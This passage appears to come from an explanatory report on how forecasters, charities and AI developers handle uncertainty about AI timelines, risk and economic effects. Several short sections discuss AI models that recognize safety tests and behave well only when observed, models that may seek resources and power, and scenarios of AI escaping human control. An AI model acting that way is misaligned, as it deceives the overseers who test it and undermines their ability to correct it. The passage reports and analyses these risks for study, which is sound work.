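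Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model shows the strengths and limits of adjustable inputs. It estimates how much effective compute AI needs to match people, using comparisons with the human brain, and includes the speedup from AI that automates research. With Davidson's original inputs, the model gave a date of 2040 for artificial general intelligence. With newer data on compute and software, the same equations give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so the model remained usable when progress turned out faster than expected. But Davidson assumed that investment would jump at a single "wakeup time", which he put at around 2034. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes this as a choice made for convenience. Users can choose an earlier wakeup, but modeling a gradual one requires a different equation.

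In its delayed update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project let users make a structural choice it had previously made itself. They can estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive from time horizons, AI company revenue or coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Each team member sets their own weights for the three methods. The team prefers uplift because it is easier to say how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

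A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubles programmers' speed today, that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would give an uplift of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. If a skeptic thinks AI makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast today, the gain must double 6.6 times, which takes 33 months. The fivefold disagreement about today's gain changes the date by only a year because both people assume exponential growth.

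All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because the same people chose the inputs for every method. The team acknowledged that it might have unintentionally leaned toward its existing views.

The update also specified that the team now forecasts what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, but some of the forecasters had assumed that they didn't. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Readers who compare his forecasts over time can't be sure that the older ones were conditional on the same assumption.

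### From takeoff speed to risk

A takeoff model can supply the weights in the law of total probability, P(Aᵢ), but not the risk in each case, P(H | Aᵢ). To see how far that goes, suppose the invented forecasters Vera and Tom both adopt the 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder, and count that as a fast takeoff. Vera puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if takeoff is fast and 7% if it is slow, so her total becomes

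0.26 × 30% + 0.74 × 7% ≈ 13.0%

Tom's figures are 13.75% and about 4.4%, which give him a total of 6.8%. The gap between their estimates has narrowed from 17 points to 6. The remaining gap comes from alignment difficulty, which the AI Futures Model isn't designed to predict.

Linking a takeoff model to a risk model such as McAleese's would produce a single figure, but that figure would be no better than the weaker model. A five-year delay in the Automated Coder, like the one Kokotajlo got by changing the growth curve, would lower McAleese's risk estimate by five points if superintelligence also came five years later. The delay would come from a model with 33 inputs, but converting it to five points would rely on one person's guess about alignment research.

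## Rethink Priorities' models for giving under different worldviews

Users of AI progress models enter only their beliefs about facts. A donor choosing between malaria nets, better conditions for farmed hens and AI safety research also has to decide how much a hen's suffering counts compared with a person's, and whether a tiny chance of saving everyone is better than a near certainty of saving a few. Since 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises donors, has built models that calculate a recommendation from answers to these questions. Users of the early models supplied their own answers, but in May 2026 Rethink Priorities also opened a fund that spends other people's donations according to the organization's own answers.

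### The 2023 model and its inputs for existential risk

The Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. For each project, it estimates how many years of healthy human life, or the equivalent for animals, $1,000 would save. Users enter a range of values for each uncertain input, and the model draws 150,000 random combinations from those ranges. For existential-risk projects, Rethink Priorities included these inputs:

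- the yearly risk of extinction in each of several future eras
- the share of that risk the project would remove over the next few decades
- the chance that the project backfires and raises the risk, which the default settings treat as "nontrivial" for AI projects
- how long humanity would survive afterwards, and how fast it would spread to other star systems

Users with views about takeoff speed or alignment difficulty have to translate them into these figures.

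In most draws, an existential-risk project makes no difference, either because no catastrophe was coming or because one happens anyway. In a few, it allows humanity to survive for thousands of years, and in others it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. By default, the model counts only effects within the first 1,000 years. If a user extends that limit, the average result swings between positive and negative from run to run and stabilizes only after billions of draws.

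The time until extinction and the speed of expansion into space affect the result most, and nobody has good evidence about either. If a user allows any chance of fast expansion, however small, existential-risk projects come out far ahead. The model also draws each input independently, as Bates did with Carlsmith's premises. Rethink Priorities warned that if projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would expand quickly, the projects' expected value could be massively negative. It called the model inadequate for definitive comparisons and recommended it mainly for seeing how assumptions lead to results.

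### How attitudes to risk change the ranking

Expected value is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Risk-neutral donors maximize it, but others may reasonably want above all to avoid the worst states of the world, spending that achieves nothing or does harm, or reliance on unknown probabilities. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* reports that the first kind of risk aversion favors helping insects and the other two count against it. Insects are extremely numerous but may feel nothing. A donor who most wants to avoid the worst case will help them in case they suffer, while one who most wants to avoid wasting money will prefer to help chickens or people.

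Rethink Priorities' 2026 model shows how large the effect can be. *How the Donor Compass model works* describes an imaginary donor who cares only about humans, including those in the far future. The table compares the donor's scores for five funds under two attitudes to risk. The skeptical attitude gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, the weight falls rapidly, to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero by the 99.9th.

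| Fund | Neutral about risk | Skeptical of the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI safety fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The neutral donor would give $10 million to biosecurity, and the skeptical donor would give it to GiveWell. The AI safety fund scores worst under the skeptical attitude, and its negative score is about 50 times as large as those of the other two catastrophe funds.

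These scores are negative because the method discounts the best outcomes but counts the worst in full. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of preventing extinction and a 1% chance of causing it. A neutral donor would fund it. Under the skeptical attitude, the 2% chance counts as about 0.07%, so the project looks harmful. A donor who distrusts extreme estimates in both directions would need a different formula. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that the 97.5% threshold is a judgment call and that a different one would have changed the results.

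### A parliament of moral views

In 2024 Rethink Priorities released the Portfolio Builder, which helps donors put together a set of grants, and the Moral Parliament Tool, which deals with uncertainty about values. Each worldview in the parliament combines moral views with attitudes to risk. Rethink Priorities scores each worldview from 0 to 1 on the importance it gives to different species, to present and future people, to preventing harm compared with creating benefits, and to values such as pleasure and justice. The Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to animals, and is highly averse to risk. The tool describes 19 invented projects in the same terms and calculates how good each one is according to each worldview.

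The user then appoints delegates to the parliament, giving each worldview a number in proportion to how plausible the user finds it. Someone split evenly between Kantian ethics and common sense might appoint ten delegates for each. Finally, the user chooses a rule for turning the delegates' views into a budget.

In an invented example, ten delegates have $10 million to spend. Six represent a worldview focused mainly on people alive today, and four represent one focused mainly on the long-term future. Each score is the value of spending $1 million on a project.

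| Worldview | Malaria nets | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people (6 delegates) | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Long-term future (4 delegates) | 0 | 100 | 70 |

Four of the tool's rules would give four different budgets.

| Rule | How it works | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | The worldview with the most delegates decides | $10 million for nets |
| Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness | The project with the highest weighted average score wins | $10 million for AI safety |
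| Moral Marketplace | Each group of delegates spends its own share | $6 million for nets, $4 million for AI safety |
| Nash bargaining | The groups look for a deal that is better for both than spending separately | $10 million for pandemic preparedness |

The weighted averages are

Nets: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

AI safety: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 100 = 40.6

Pandemic preparedness: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 70 = 32.8

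The bargain starts from the marketplace budget, which is worth 64 points to the present-focused delegates and 400 to the future-focused ones. Spending everything on pandemic preparedness is worth 80 and 700 points respectively, so both groups gain. Under standard Nash bargaining, the delegates choose the deal with the largest product of gains, which here is the pandemic deal, at 16 × 300 = 4,800.

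Averaging the scores makes sense only if a point means the same under both worldviews. If we divide the future-focused scores by ten, AI safety's average falls to 4.6 and pandemic preparedness wins with 7.6. We can't determine which scale is right from either moral view. Nash bargaining gives the same answer on both scales, which is a good reason to prefer it when the scales are arbitrary. But it also leaves out real differences in how much is at stake, which some people consider the most important fact about existential risk.

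Rethink Priorities applied the tool to the effective altruism community, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. About two-thirds of its members identified as utilitarians in a 2019 survey, so the team gave utilitarian worldviews two-thirds of the delegates. My Favorite Theory favored preventing global catastrophes, Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness divided the money between shrimp welfare and AI, and ranked-choice voting favored shrimp. Approval voting, the marketplace and Nash bargaining spread the money more widely. The team's first takeaway was that "the method you use to navigate uncertainty matters a lot." Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* adds that these methods may matter more than moral theories, especially for someone who finds many theories slightly plausible.

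### One budget from 14 worldviews

The Cross-Cause Fund divides donations among eight existing funds. Two work on global health, three on animal welfare, and one each on AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. Rethink Priorities first estimates what each fund would achieve with more money, measured in the fund's own units, such as years of human life saved or years of chicken suffering averted. These estimates are the same for every worldview.

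The fund launched with 14 worldviews, each of which sets how much different species count, how much to discount effects in six future periods, and how to treat risk. Five, with a combined weight of 30%, give no value to effects more than 100 years from now. The model uses each worldview to convert the estimates into scores. It then allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives money because the best opportunities are funded first. It repeats this under each rule for combining worldviews and takes a weighted average of the resulting budgets. The model had nine rules at launch and six by November.

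When Rethink Priorities launched the fund, animal welfare received 46% of the money, and global health and catastrophic risks shared the rest. Nenadov Webster reported in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round of grants exceeded $700,000. Rethink Priorities says on its website that it is less confident in the split among AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons than in the other shares, because that split depends on how much each contributes to total extinction risk.

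### Where the weights came from

Staff at Rethink Priorities set the weights for the worldviews, drawing on their own research and conversations with experts. Marcus Davis, who runs the organization, said that he chose the rules for combining worldviews. The team had reviewed the literature and commissioned a report from Harry Lloyd, a philosopher who specializes in moral uncertainty. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* states that the team prioritizes bargaining methods to stop one extreme view from taking over the budget.

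Some of the supposedly factual inputs also depend heavily on judgment. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, a forum member, Vasco Grilo, asked how the team had estimated the number of hens that cage-free campaigns help per dollar. The researcher who made the estimate replied that it drew on two sources. An outside evaluator put the figure at 11, with a range of 2 to 44. The campaign group reported 2, which the researcher multiplied by between 6 and 15 because campaigns speed up reforms, and then cut by 70% because new money probably achieves less than past money did. Weighting the two sources equally, the researcher estimated 10 hens per dollar. The researcher called the 70% "a rough guess", and found a typo in the published range while answering.

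Publishing the steps let an outsider find the weak point in a few minutes' reading, and the organization corrected a mistake. People who disagree with the weights can enter their own in Donor Compass, a public version of the model. Using it takes some expertise. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' launch post could not tell what 20% or 50% meant on the slider for AI risk, and a colleague was equally confused.

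### How transformative AI enters

At launch, the model reduced the value of everything except AI safety by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI causes extinction or makes other charities' work pointless. Davis said he had informally asked several people, including some at AI companies, and settled on 40% using his own judgment. He hoped to replace the figure with one from a formal survey.

One commenter doubted that 46% for animal welfare could be right given the pace of AI. Davis replied that raising the discount to 90% would hardly change animal welfare's share. AI safety would gain little, and catastrophic risks as a whole would get less, because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear weapons.

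The skeptical donor's scores above may explain why. A 90% discount cuts GiveWell's score from 19,796 to about 1,980. The AI safety fund's score is negative, meaning that its expected effect in the model is harmful, so no discount on other charities would give a donor a reason to support it.

However, the discount covers only part of what a high risk from AI would imply. Christiano thinks a takeover within three years is about as likely as not if development continues at full speed. Someone who agrees would probably also think that AI safety work has more risk to reduce. Davis's test changed the value of the other charities but not the estimate for AI safety, so it probably understates how much beliefs about AI matter.

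By November, the team had replaced the single discount with a multiplier for each fund and was modeling extinction separately. A multiplier above 1 means AI would make a fund's work more effective, for instance by speeding up research. The fund's own budget uses the same multipliers under every worldview, so unlike the LEAP forecasts, it doesn't show separate results for slow and rapid AI progress. Donors who want those results have to enter their own multipliers in Donor Compass.

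### False precision and missing worldviews

Rethink Priorities agrees that a budget with exact percentages can look more certain than it is, and considers many nearby allocations just as defensible. It publishes a single allocation because a fund must decide where each dollar goes, and a range doesn't specify that. This is a good reason to choose one allocation, but a fund can publish a range alongside it. In May the team promised a detailed analysis of how the results change with the inputs, and in November it was still preparing one.

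Another forum member, Nick Laing, objected that the researchers' backgrounds leaned toward animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and that a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions needs a more balanced team. Davis disputed that description and replied that no organization in effective altruism is unbiased on this question, which is why his publishes its assumptions. He asked critics to identify specific inputs they thought were wrong, and added that he had heard complaints of bias from supporters of all three causes. Such complaints don't show that the balance is right, and few donors have time to check hundreds of inputs. The organization discloses that it has received grants from the groups behind six of the eight funds, though it takes no part in their grantmaking.

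Some critics named specific gaps. Grilo pointed out that the Donor Compass quiz has no option between giving animals no weight and counting a shrimp as 0.1% of a human. Someone who weighs animals by neuron count would put a shrimp at about a millionth of a human. The team replied that it had simplified the quiz after testing and that users can set other values in the advanced mode. Another commenter gave consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by their results, much less weight than the fund's 60%, and could not find W. D. Ross's theory of duties among the worldviews.

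Adding more worldviews would only partly solve that problem. The model has to give every option a single number, which suits consequentialism but not theories based on duties or rights. Rethink Priorities therefore describes its non-consequentialist worldviews as proxies for what such theories would recommend. A donor who rejects adding up benefits altogether can't express that view by changing the weights.

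### Results that hinge on a few inputs

A forum member named Clara asked whether the results depend heavily on giving any weight at all to effects more than 500 years away, and the team confirmed that they can. In the human-focused example, the donor counts those effects at a tenth of their value, and the biosecurity fund scores about 10³¹. The donor would have to count them at about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ of their value to bring the fund's far-future value down to GiveWell's score. Nobody can seriously claim to know such a number, so in practice the donor must either give these effects no weight or let them determine the result.

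The team's answer is that having many worldviews softens this choice, since some of them ignore the far future. Whether it does depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a donor gives 80% weight to the skeptical attitude in the table and 20% to the neutral one. If each worldview controls its share of $10 million, GiveWell receives $8 million and biosecurity receives $2 million. Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness gives biosecurity the entire $10 million, because its average score is

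0.2 × (1.12 × 10³¹) + 0.8 × (−5.18 × 10²⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰

With a 5% weight on the neutral attitude, biosecurity would still receive the whole budget. No evidence can settle what this weight should be, but lowering it to 4% would make biosecurity's average negative and move the whole budget to GiveWell.

The far-future estimates also assume that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterward if it survives. The team chose this assumption partly because it is common among people who work on catastrophic risks, but they admitted that the danger might stay constant or keep returning. In either case, preventing one catastrophe would be worth much less, because another would be likely to follow.

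### What holds across worldviews

Attitudes to risk matter least for the farmed animal projects. Rethink Priorities' earlier research found campaigns for cage-free hens cost-effective under nearly all the reasonable kinds and levels of risk aversion it considered. A member of the team, answering readers' questions, explained that such work is likely to make a difference, like global health work, and has a huge scale, like existential-risk work. But under a worldview that gives animals no moral weight, every animal welfare fund scores zero.

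GiveWell's estimated benefits are also stable, falling by only about 1% when the donor becomes skeptical of the best outcomes. But its rank rises, because the catastrophe funds drop from far above it to far below it. Existential-risk projects rank first only for people who count the far future and accept small chances of enormous benefits.

The advice to spread money across causes is less robust than it appears. Diminishing returns support it for large budgets, because even a donor with a single worldview would eventually fund more than one cause. For smaller budgets, it depends heavily on the rules used to combine moral views. Averaging over several rules produces a mixed budget even when each rule would put all the money into a different cause, so the mix partly reflects uncertainty about which rule to use.

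Even the finding about hens covers only the effects in the model. Grilo estimated that cage-free campaigns affect soil ants and termites much more than they affect chickens, through the land used to grow chicken feed, but he didn't know whether the insects would be better or worse off. The team replied that it leaves out indirect effects because it can't yet estimate them fairly for every project. Laing thought effects 500 years away were just as unknowable and would have left out both. The team defended treating them differently by pointing to existing research on existential risk and to wide agreement that human extinction would be bad, whereas nobody knows whether a given change in land use is good or bad for insects.

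## AI reports that set out scenarios without probabilities

Rethink Priorities has to give every worldview a weight because its fund can't spend money otherwise, but an organization that only publishes a report can leave the weights out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has published scenarios without probabilities for how hard alignment will be and how AI will affect the economy. The *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, also gives no probabilities for its scenarios of AI progress up to 2030.

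### Three scenarios for alignment difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible. It divides this range into three scenarios and describes the company's role in each.

| Scenario | What it supposes | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are largely sufficient, and a catastrophic safety failure is very unlikely | Speed up beneficial uses of AI, and perhaps help governments deal with its effects on society |
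| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | People cannot control systems much more capable than themselves, or dictate their values | Gather evidence that safety methods don't work, and warn the world not to build such systems |

The existing methods were reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which an AI model gives much of the feedback by applying written principles. Anthropic also described a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the world might halt AI progress while researchers work on safety.

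Anthropic planned for all three scenarios with what it called a portfolio of research, which aimed to develop better techniques for making AI safe and better ways to measure how safe a system is. In the optimistic scenario, the measurements would confirm that systems are safe. In the intermediate one, where Anthropic expected its research to make the most difference, the techniques might prevent a catastrophe. In the pessimistic one, the techniques would fail, and the measurements would help convince governments and other companies that the problem can't be solved.

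Anthropic did give a probability for another question, saying in a footnote that the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade was more than 10%. When readers asked online about the three scenarios, an Anthropic researcher declined to give an official distribution but said that staff views averaged out to roughly equal weights, because there was little evidence either way. The researcher added that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario would be terrifying. People who read only the official document could not tell whether the company considered that scenario a serious possibility or a remote one.

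### Evidence that fits two scenarios

Ordinary safety tests may not show which scenario is true. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A model could pass every test because it is safe, or because it recognizes the tests and behaves well only when observed.

In an invented example, a reader starts by giving each scenario a weight of one-third. A new model then passes all its safety tests. Suppose the chance of this was 90% in the optimistic scenario, 45% in the intermediate one, where problems tend to be visible, and 90% in the pessimistic one, where the model can hide them. The reader's new weight for the pessimistic scenario is

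0.90 / (0.90 + 0.45 + 0.90) = 40%

The good result has made the reader more pessimistic as well as more optimistic, at the expense of the intermediate scenario.

A more useful test is one that a deceptive model would probably fail. In 2023 Anthropic hoped that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a neural network performs, would provide such a test. Suppose researchers look inside the same model and find no sign of deception, and that the chance of this result was 90%, 60% and 30% in the three scenarios, ordered from optimistic to pessimistic. The pessimistic weight then falls from 40% to 20%, and the optimistic weight rises to 60%. How far the reader should shift the weights depends on how often a deceptive model would escape detection, which nobody can measure without examples of deceptive models. Anthropic planned to create some by deliberately training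 dangerous traits into models too weak to do harm.

### Where Anthropic thinks matters stand

Some of this evidence has since become available. In *Alignment is not solved*, a post on his personal blog, Leike (2026), who works on alignment at Anthropic, described how the company uses one AI agent to tempt a model into misbehaving and another to judge the result. By this measure, which he called very imperfect but the best available, models became much better aligned during 2025. Researchers also examined the models' internals to estimate how much of the improvement came from models recognizing tests, and concluded that this played a fairly minor part. They removed training data that had made one model especially likely to recognize tests, and the finished model recognized them less and behaved better.

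Leike was more optimistic than ever and thought alignment increasingly looked solvable. But he described current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce, and he considered the alignment of superintelligence unsolved. His view fits the intermediate scenario from 2023, which lies between an optimistic one where existing methods are nearly enough and a pessimistic one where no method will be enough.

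His colleague Evan Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he thought it increasingly unlikely that a model would acquire coherent misaligned goals from the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. He was still concerned that later training on long tasks that involve influencing the world might favor agents that seek resources and power. He had earlier estimated a 20–25% chance that this route to misalignment would be catastrophic. Individual employees have therefore published more about the odds than the company did in 2023.

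Anthropic's official documents from 2026 concern particular models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, concluded that its models had no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, but found some misalignment in specific contexts. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on April 7, covered the model Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that some of its statements covered only risks from failures like those it had found in that model, not all future alignment risks. The clarification is important because one would expect a favorable finding about today's models in the optimistic scenario and in much of the pessimistic one.

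### Decisions that cannot wait for the answer

Each of the three scenarios leads to a different decision. Anthropic would campaign against building advanced AI if it knew that alignment was impossible, and it could concentrate on other problems if it knew that alignment was easy. But it won't know which scenario is true when it has to decide whether to train its next model.

A reader replying to an Anthropic researcher in 2023 argued that a portfolio doesn't solve this problem, because building more capable models quickly is fairly harmless in the optimistic scenario and very dangerous in the pessimistic one, so Anthropic can't hedge between them. The reader also suspected that weighting the scenarios equally made it too easy to defend any decision by citing whichever one supports it. Anthropic had acknowledged the trade-off but argued that some safety problems appear only in large models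 and some safety methods work only on them, so researchers working on models far behind the leading ones would learn too little.

Both arguments depend on the probabilities assigned to the scenarios. The Anthropic researcher said that much of the company's work was aimed at the easier scenarios because progress there was most efficient, and gave the example of raising the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 30%. That gain is worth ten times as much in a scenario with a 50% chance of being true as in one with a 5% chance. Anthropic's choice of projects must therefore reflect some view of these probabilities, even though the 2023 document doesn't include one.

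Anthropic adopted the rule that, under uncertainty, it should always assume it may be in a pessimistic scenario "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not". This puts the burden of proof on optimists, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is sufficient. The company also planned to commit to developing models beyond certain levels of ability only if it could meet safety standards. Outsiders can check that kind of commitment more easily than the rule, because a model's abilities are easier to measure than the difficulty of alignment.

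### Economic policies tied to unemployment

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sorted nine policy ideas from economists and other researchers into scenarios by how severe the economic disruption proves to be, without necessarily endorsing them. Training grants and faster permits for power lines would suit nearly all scenarios. Aid for displaced workers and taxes on computing power would suit a moderate disruption with measurable job losses, while national investment funds with stakes in AI would suit a faster one. The paper's moderate scenario involves falling wages and lost jobs "for large portions of the workforce", a description vague enough that people could disagree about when the scenario has begun.

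In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed an economic policy framework for the United States, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger. According to Brookings, Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to publish such a framework.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for all Americans, insurance against lower wages in a new job, training grants |
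| About 10% | Unemployment benefits that last longer automatically, help for people who have used them up, rules to slow the loss of jobs |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, and possibly a universal basic income and new taxes on capital or AI use |

Most of these policies don't require a forecast, because governments can measure unemployment every month, which they can't do for alignment difficulty. Congress could pass a law today that extends benefits when unemployment reaches a given level, even if its members disagree about how likely that is.

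The trigger isn't enough for every decision. Unemployment of 10% could come from a temporary shock or from a lasting fall in the demand for human work. Anthropic warned that some policies that help in a temporary shock would make a lasting change harder to deal with, because they tie income more closely to having a job. The investment accounts need years to grow, so they have to start before any disruption is visible. If each dollar spent now would prevent $20 of hardship in a severe disruption and do nothing otherwise, spending it is worthwhile if the chance of a severe disruption is above 5%. A legislator would need to know whether the chance is above 5%, but wouldn't need a precise probability.

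### Three economic futures

In September, Anthropic's economists published a model of three possible scenarios and wrote, "we attach no probabilities to them". *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US output in 2030 would be 1.6% higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five people in office and professional occupations would be unemployed. The economists matched each scenario to published predictions. The modest one is close to Acemoglu's estimate, and the extreme one resembles accounts such as *AI 2027*.

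The scenarios don't correspond neatly to the policy framework. The economists also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose typical answers implied a future close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, puts unemployment in that future at around 5%. The policies in the first row of the table would therefore apply in two of the three scenarios, even though workers' share of national income falls from 60% to about 56% in the substantial one. Anthropic had recommended watching that share as well as unemployment, but didn't set a trigger for it.

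Korinek and colleagues think today's economic data fit either the modest scenario or the very beginning of a more extreme one. The scenarios in their model diverge almost entirely after 2027, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reported that they think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on. Economists who reviewed the model disagreed about how likely the extreme scenario is, though nobody stated a probability. Some thought the model was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated changes already visible in the data.

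About 10% of the surveyed public held views in line with the extreme scenario, but treating that share of people as a 10% chance would repeat the mistake in the first LEAP results. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said his personal view was that the technology will keep improving very fast but will spread through the economy more slowly. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* described all three scenarios, but its headline used only the 32% gain from the extreme one, and the economists had no probability for the headline to include.

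### How an international panel words disagreement

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio led the writing of the second edition, published in February (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of an advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content. They make no policy recommendations.

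The writers define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They state a shared judgment about AI at the time: "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". They report a dispute about the future: "Experts disagree about the likelihood and potential severity of loss of control scenarios". According to the writers, some experts find even human extinction plausible. Others find such outcomes implausible because they think either that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

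The statement of agreement is definite enough for evidence to show it is wrong, but it also goes out of date quickly. The report considered research published before December 2025, when AI could complete software tasks of about half an hour with 80% reliability. It projected that AI would reach tasks of several hours by 2027 if the existing trend continued, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours by May 2026.

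The statement of dispute gives readers the reasons on each side but not how far apart the estimates are. It would be equally true if half the experts put the risk at 1% and half at 2%, or if their estimates ranged from Yampolskiy's 99% to LeCun's zero. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a commentary for lawyers, could only repeat that views on the likelihood vary widely.

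The report does give probabilities elsewhere. It includes both groups' forecasts from the METR pilot on whether AI progress will soon triple in speed, and it mentions the condition that removed most of the gap between them. It gives no probability for loss of control, which it summarizes as a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

They do break the risk into three requirements: AI systems must have the abilities to undermine human control, they must be inclined to use them that way, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Readers could treat these requirements like Carlsmith's premises, but would have to supply all three probabilities themselves.

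### Four paths to 2030

For AI progress, Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Possible cause | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does some tasks that take people hours, but makes mistakes and needs a lot of help | Larger training runs stop paying off, or investment collapses | The speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
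| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant but struggles to learn new skills | Shortages of chips, data or energy | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer with little supervision | More computing power and better algorithms | The growth in computer chips' power over five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work and pursues broad goals independently | Breakthroughs, and AI that helps to develop AI | The improvement in DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

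The writers call all four plausible and conclude that governments need contingency plans for several scenarios. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources repeated the range without probabilities in its *International AI safety report 2026*. By contrast, LEAP's experts have assigned probabilities to their three scenarios.

The OECD scenarios support different decisions, although the paper mostly leaves readers to work these out. For example, a law might apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If progress stalls, the law will probably keep covering the most capable systems. If algorithms improve at the fastest rate the paper treats as possible, developers could build equally capable models with a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power by 2030, and many of these would fall outside the law. A legislator who takes that possibility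 seriously would base the law on what models can do, or require regular revisions of the threshold.

The risk of loss of control also depends on the scenario. If progress stalls, AI systems still won't be able to carry out long plans reliably, so they will lack some of the abilities needed to meet the first requirement. If progress accelerates, they may well have those abilities, and safety will depend on what they are inclined to do and what people allow them to do. A minister preparing for that scenario would limit their access to power grids, banks and cloud computing, but these limits would also prevent useful applications. To decide whether to impose them now, the minister needs some idea of how likely acceleration is, and "plausible" could mean 3% or 40%.

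Readers can update the probabilities they assign to the scenarios as evidence comes in. By May 2026, AI could do software tasks that take people hours, which is roughly what the stalled scenario describes for 2030. Progress, at least in software, would have to stop soon for that description to be accurate in 2030. This makes the scenario less likely than it was in February, but nobody can say by how much without a starting probability.

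### The argument over the missing numbers

There is no accepted basis for assigning probabilities to these scenarios. Nobody has seen a comparable transition, and Bengio and colleagues judge that there is too little evidence to tell whether today's AI abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control. Readers could give a figure in an official report more weight than the evidence supports. Climate scientists have defended publishing scenarios without probabilities on similar grounds.

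Leaving out probabilities also makes it easier for a broad group to collaborate. Hinton and Acemoglu are both senior advisers to the international report, although Hinton has put the existential threat at more than 50% and Acemoglu expects AI to have only modest economic effects. A compromise figure might have represented neither, as Keith warned. Both could accept that AI in late 2025 lacked the abilities to escape control and that experts disagree about the future. Officials from countries with very different policies can cite such a report without adopting anyone's forecast.

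Without probabilities, readers can't tell a remote scenario from a likely one. Bengio and colleagues use "plausible" for a halt in AI progress, for systems that match people at all mental work, and for the extinction that some experts fear. A cautious reader may treat all three as equally likely, as Schneider predicted users of climate scenarios would, and a skeptical reader may ignore the most alarming.

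The report could include estimates of loss of control without settling on a single number. It printed the METR pilot's probabilities without endorsing them, and it could do the same here, listing each forecaster's definition and assumptions alongside the estimate. Choosing which estimates to include would be contentious, because many come from small or unrepresentative groups. A minister couldn't base a policy on the resulting range alone, but she would know how widely the estimates differ.

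## How audiences respond when experts show their disagreement

If the next *International AI Safety Report* printed individual estimates of extinction risk, Yampolskiy's 99% could appear next to LeCun's zero, and some readers would conclude that the experts know nothing. The main worry about conditional reporting is that readers who see experts disagree will trust them less and become less willing to support action, and that companies and politicians will then quote whichever scenario suits them. Researchers have tested some of these effects, mostly on climate change, health and official statistics. They found some support for the worry, but the average effects are small and depend on how experts present the disagreement.

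### Trust in the experts

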